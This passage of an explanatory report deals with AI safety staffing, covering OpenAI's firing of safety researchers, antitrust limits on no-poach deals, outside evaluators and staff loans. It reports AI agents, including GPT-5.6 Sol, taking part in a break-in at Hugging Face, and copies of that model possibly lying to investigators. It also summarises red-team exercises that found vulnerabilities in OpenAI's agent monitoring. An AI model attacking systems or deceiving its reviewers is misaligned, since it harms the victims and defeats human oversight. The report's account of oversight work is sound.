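OpenAI said the researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (republished as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' own account and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that staff weren't approved to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

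The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had needed that access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself wasn't the problem. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

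On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and that such abrupt terminations were "chilling the open culture" of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and to preserve open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations.

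Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives then asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it had dismissed them for sharing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members wanted answers by 13 November. No answer seems to be public. OpenAI also hasn't published the findings of its investigation, the rules it says the researchers broke, or the information it says they mishandled. The researchers say they never got a written explanation.

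Without those facts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone. But the researchers were prominent internal critics, and at least two of them had a duty or permission to talk to the outsiders in question. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's history. Their belief is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened.

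Staff react to what they believe could happen to them, so the chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right. In the earlier model, a developer with 100 specialists has a 1.35% risk of catastrophe, and losing three raises it to 1.44%. If the remaining 97 became 5% less effective because they were afraid to raise problems or consult outsiders, the risk would rise further to 1.58%, so the fear would add more risk than the departures. The 5% is invented, but Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to do either.

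OpenAI still works with METR, one of its four outside assessors, though the three feared it might cut ties. But these assessors depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them, and the researchers' letter also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would protect OpenAI's secrets better than searching personal phones after a leak, and employees would know what they were allowed to say.

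### Why developers can't agree to leave each other's staff alone

Developers that promised not to recruit each other's safety staff, even to prevent harmful moves, would very probably break the law in the United States.

In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to approach one another's employees with job offers. The companies settled and promised to stop. About 64,000 workers joined a class action over the same practices, and in 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm had already settled for $20 million. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute no-poaching agreements as crimes when they aren't part of a legitimate collaboration between the companies.

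A safety motive probably wouldn't protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition is unsafe. Developers would need Congress to create an exemption for AI safety staff.

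An exemption might not lower risk anyway. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) estimated that the earlier agreements reduced salaries at the companies involved by 5.6%. If safety specialists' pay fell by that much, the invented supply figures used earlier imply that a field of 1,000 would lose about 17 people within a year or two and 84 after five years. The agreement would also block moves from well-staffed developers to poorly staffed ones, which are the moves most likely to reduce total risk.

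A developer can still legally decide not to recruit from a rival's small safety team, as long as it doesn't coordinate that decision with anyone. If two developers lend each other specialists for a joint project, a narrow promise not to hire the people on loan may also be lawful, provided the project reasonably needs it.

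## How developers share specialists without hiring them away

A developer can get help from specialists it doesn't employ by letting outside evaluators work in its offices, exchanging tests with a rival, or borrowing a rival's staff for a while. Nobody has to resign, so other developers lose little or no protection. But these specialists may also work with the developer's competitors, and a developer that fears for its secrets may show them too little for them to be much help.

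### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented visit followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, went to OpenAI's offices to study how the models had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days, then had them back twice in August after they noticed gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

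METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI defined the period under review and could redact any non-public information. Its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. According to the team, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report.

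Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught the copies making mistakes and couldn't rule out that some had lied. More staff would have helped, but METR has few to spare.

The team also admitted they worried that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. That worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stand by its conclusions. Refusing payment evidently doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

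In a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, and it couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

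A METR employee had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the results to March. So METR helped find holes in both companies' monitoring within a few months, using very few people, and neither company lost a specialist to the other. The only loss elsewhere was the work those people would otherwise have done, so the offset ratio is probably low.

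### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more independence in September 2026 than they first offered in negotiations. Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

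Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced ten days later, comes fairly close to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes it as the highest of three planned tiers. OpenAI's four agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
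| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing a risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
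| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

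OpenAI has not yet agreed on the scope of a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Transluce both intend for Transluce to conduct a longer review in early 2027 but have not committed to it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. That would put off anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI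 must approve each member of the assessment team. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

A narrow scope has some advantages for a small team with a few months. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it examines, and may learn more about that run than it would from a hurried look at everything. But OpenAI helped choose the questions, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessors are unlikely to find a problem outside their assigned areas, particularly if OpenAI doesn't want them to find it.

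Funding creates another problem. Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly but expects nonprofit evaluators to use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty's owner, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter from evaluators said that placed evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the company they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

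But Accenture has far more people than METR. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and Accenture will offer the same service to other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That could greatly increase the number of evaluators. But Accenture, the evaluator best able to staff several developers at once, may also have the most to lose by criticising them.

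### Joint work between rivals

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Each company ran its own tests and relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that they wouldn't interfere with the testing. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that OpenAI found Claude 4 models respected the priority of instructions well but did less well when testers tried to get past their trained-in safeguards.

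Each company published its own results, so neither could hide a bad one. But the tests covered only models that were already public, and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results came out. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out. Commercial rivalry is at least as likely a reason. In late July, about four weeks before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of use. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, Anthropic kept access open for evaluation and safety work, so this kind of cooperation can survive a commercial dispute.

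The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, brings developers' specialists together more regularly. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the Forum. In 2025 it announced that all of them had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The public can read the Forum's technical guidance but not what members tell each other about particular threats. The Forum doesn't inspect its members, so a developer can belong and still have poor safeguards.

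In the SL5 Task Force, security engineers from several developers help write a standard for defending models against the most capable states. The work doesn't require access to a rival's servers, and any developer can use the standard. But it doesn't protect anyone until a developer pays to implement it, and the developers with the weakest security may be the least willing to pay.

None of these arrangements has one developer's employee work at another developer. There seems to be no public case of a developer lending safety or security staff to a rival. The closest example is Greenblatt's contract with METR, which was between two nonprofits.

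Loans could be worth trying. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous developers, A had 100 specialists and B had 10. Suppose A lends B ten people for six months, and after they return, B keeps half the benefit because they leave behind tools and trained colleagues. If the risks are yearly, then over two years A's risk rises by 0.15 percentage points and B's falls by 1.91, an offset ratio of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for a permanent move. The loan achieves about three quarters of the permanent move's net benefit while raising A's risk by only a quarter as much.

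This depends on the work lasting. If B's protection disappeared as soon as the ten people left, the ratio would be 0.20 again, and the net benefit would be only a quarter of that from a permanent move. Lending people to build a monitoring system or train a new team therefore makes more sense than lending them to watch for intruders. A would still be hard to persuade, because it bears all the losses and strengthens a competitor.

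### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter goes much further, committing OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

Carrying this out could shift the work of thousands of OpenAI employees to the leading rival. That might lower risk even if few of them were safety specialists, because the leader would have one less competitor and could more easily slow down. But OpenAI's engineers could also make the leader faster, and everyone would depend more on a single company's safeguards.

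The clause was still in the charter in March 2026, when Felstead analysed it. OpenAI hasn't publicly indicated that any rival meets the conditions, and it isn't clear how a rival could. The charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say who estimates its chance of success. OpenAI would also have to work out the details in a separate agreement with the rival. The promise leaves too much to OpenAI's judgement for other developers to plan around it.

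### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

Joint tests, incident reports and shared research don't normally limit what a developer can sell, so they would probably get the more lenient treatment. A loan of staff probably would too, if the visitors kept away from prices, customers and release plans, and any promise not to recruit them was narrow. An agreement to pause development together is much riskier, even if the aim is to fix a danger, because a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks the charter's clause could raise the same problem once OpenAI and a rival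 agreed to act on it.

Felstead argues that uncertainty can put companies off even projects that courts would allow, and proposes several ways to reduce it:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It already guarantees qualifying joint research the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses instead of triple, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.
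- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could update and reissue the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they start.

The last option needs no new law or guidelines, and it would suit a staff loan because the companies can say in advance who will go and what they will see. However, Tom's Guide notes that the FTC has opened an investigation of the whole industry, which may make company lawyers more cautious.

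Antitrust law probably does more to explain why developers haven't paused jointly than why they haven't lent each other staff. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without any antitrust reform, and no developer seems to have asked for permission to lend staff and been refused.

### How other industries lend experts

American nuclear operators have lent each other experts since 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident led them to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO and helps fund it. INPO sends a team to inspect each plant roughly every two years, and some of the inspectors are on loan from other operators. Other employees work at INPO for longer, often around two years, and then return to their companies with what they have learned.

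INPO doesn't publish the grades it gives plants, but other operators' chief executives hear about them, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. INPO's criticism can also end careers. In 1988 it helped force out the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, whose control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. Peer review doesn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO's reviewers and federal inspectors had missed the damage.

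After Chernobyl, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) began organising similar reviews internationally in 1989. It covers almost all commercial reactors and also relies heavily on staff on loan. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it began reviewing plants every four years instead of about every six, which suggests that its own members thought the old system was too weak.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear operators "hostages of each other", because a bad accident at one plant could close them all. AI developers are in a similar position, as the political reaction to the Hugging Face incident showed. But nuclear operators also face a regulator that can shut down a plant, while no AI developer risks being shut down for turning reviewers away.

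Nuclear operators also have less to hide from each other. An engineer visiting another company's reactor would learn little that helps win its customers, and when INPO began, most operators had local monopolies. Many American plants have since started selling power in competitive markets, and the reviews have continued. So this kind of lending can survive competition, although starting it among fierce rivals may be harder than continuing it.

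American electric utilities lend each other repair crews after storms. The utility that asks for help pays the costs, and others can refuse if they need their own crews. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, about 60,000 workers from across the United States and Canada took part in the repairs. Florida Power & Light reconnected more than four million customers within ten days, helped both by the borrowed crews and by the about $3 billion it had spent strengthening its network over the previous decade.

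Electric utilities can lend each other repair crews after a hurricane because it hits one region while crews elsewhere can wait. AI developers seldom have specialists with time to spare, and a flaw in common software would keep all their security teams busy at once. A break-in at a single developer is more comparable to a hurricane. American utilities also have a mutual aid scheme for cyberattacks. Its members sign confidentiality agreements and can volunteer experts to a company under attack. There is little public evidence of how well the scheme works, but AI developers could copy its rules without promising to lend anyone permanently.

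Since 2017, companies have lent specialists to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rather than to rivals, through the government's Industry 100 scheme. The specialists need security clearance and usually work there part-time, while their employers continue to pay their salaries. Their work can help the whole country, but most accounts of the scheme's success come from the agency itself.

AI developers could lend staff to government AI institutes on similar terms. The institutes already work with developers, and OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both the American and British ones, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A secondee shouldn't test models from their employer's rivals, but could help design tests for all developers' models. Secondments would give the institutes experienced people whose salaries they couldn't match.

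### One evaluator at several developers

Developers' main worry about placed evaluators is that they might take secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such a ban could apply to individuals but hardly to whole organisations. Even a ban on individuals would be expensive for an organisation as small as METR, which would need a separate team for each developer.

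METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a less restrictive approach. Only researchers involved in evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename even within METR. New employees practise handling awkward questions. Test methods circulate more widely inside METR, so what someone learns about testing at one developer can still help at the next.

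Secrecy can also hide what an evaluator most needs to see. Anthropic understandably keeps its models' architecture from METR, since a rival could probably use it. But the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worried about new designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may not notice such a change until it affects the model's behaviour.

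An evaluator that works with several developers is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to one developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. In May other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, probed METR's systems. Meanwhile, a bug had exposed some sensitive model output. METR found no sign that the attackers had seen it, but learned of the bug only when an outside researcher reported it.

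METR has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a security engineer, so sharing evaluators also adds to demand for security specialists. OpenAI's rule that devices stay in the building reduces the risk of leaks through an evaluator, but it makes the evaluator somewhat less independent, because the company controls the equipment.

An evaluator that works with several developers can also miss the same flaw at each of them. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a mistake in its methods could affect all five. Suppose five developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. One evaluator using the same method on every model would have a 20% chance of missing the flaw in all five, compared with about 0.03% for five independent evaluators.

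But the chance that at least one developer keeps the flaw is 67% with five separate evaluators and 20% with one shared evaluator. If a catastrophe at one developer is about as bad as a catastrophe at several, the shared evaluator is safer, despite its blind spots. Separate evaluators do better only if whoever finds the flaw can warn the other developers in time, because then all five would have to miss it for any developer to keep it.

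The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement might allow such a warning if the developer whose model had the flaw chose to give it. The evaluator may not be free to do so. One contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a flaw in an unreleased model would probably count as confidential.
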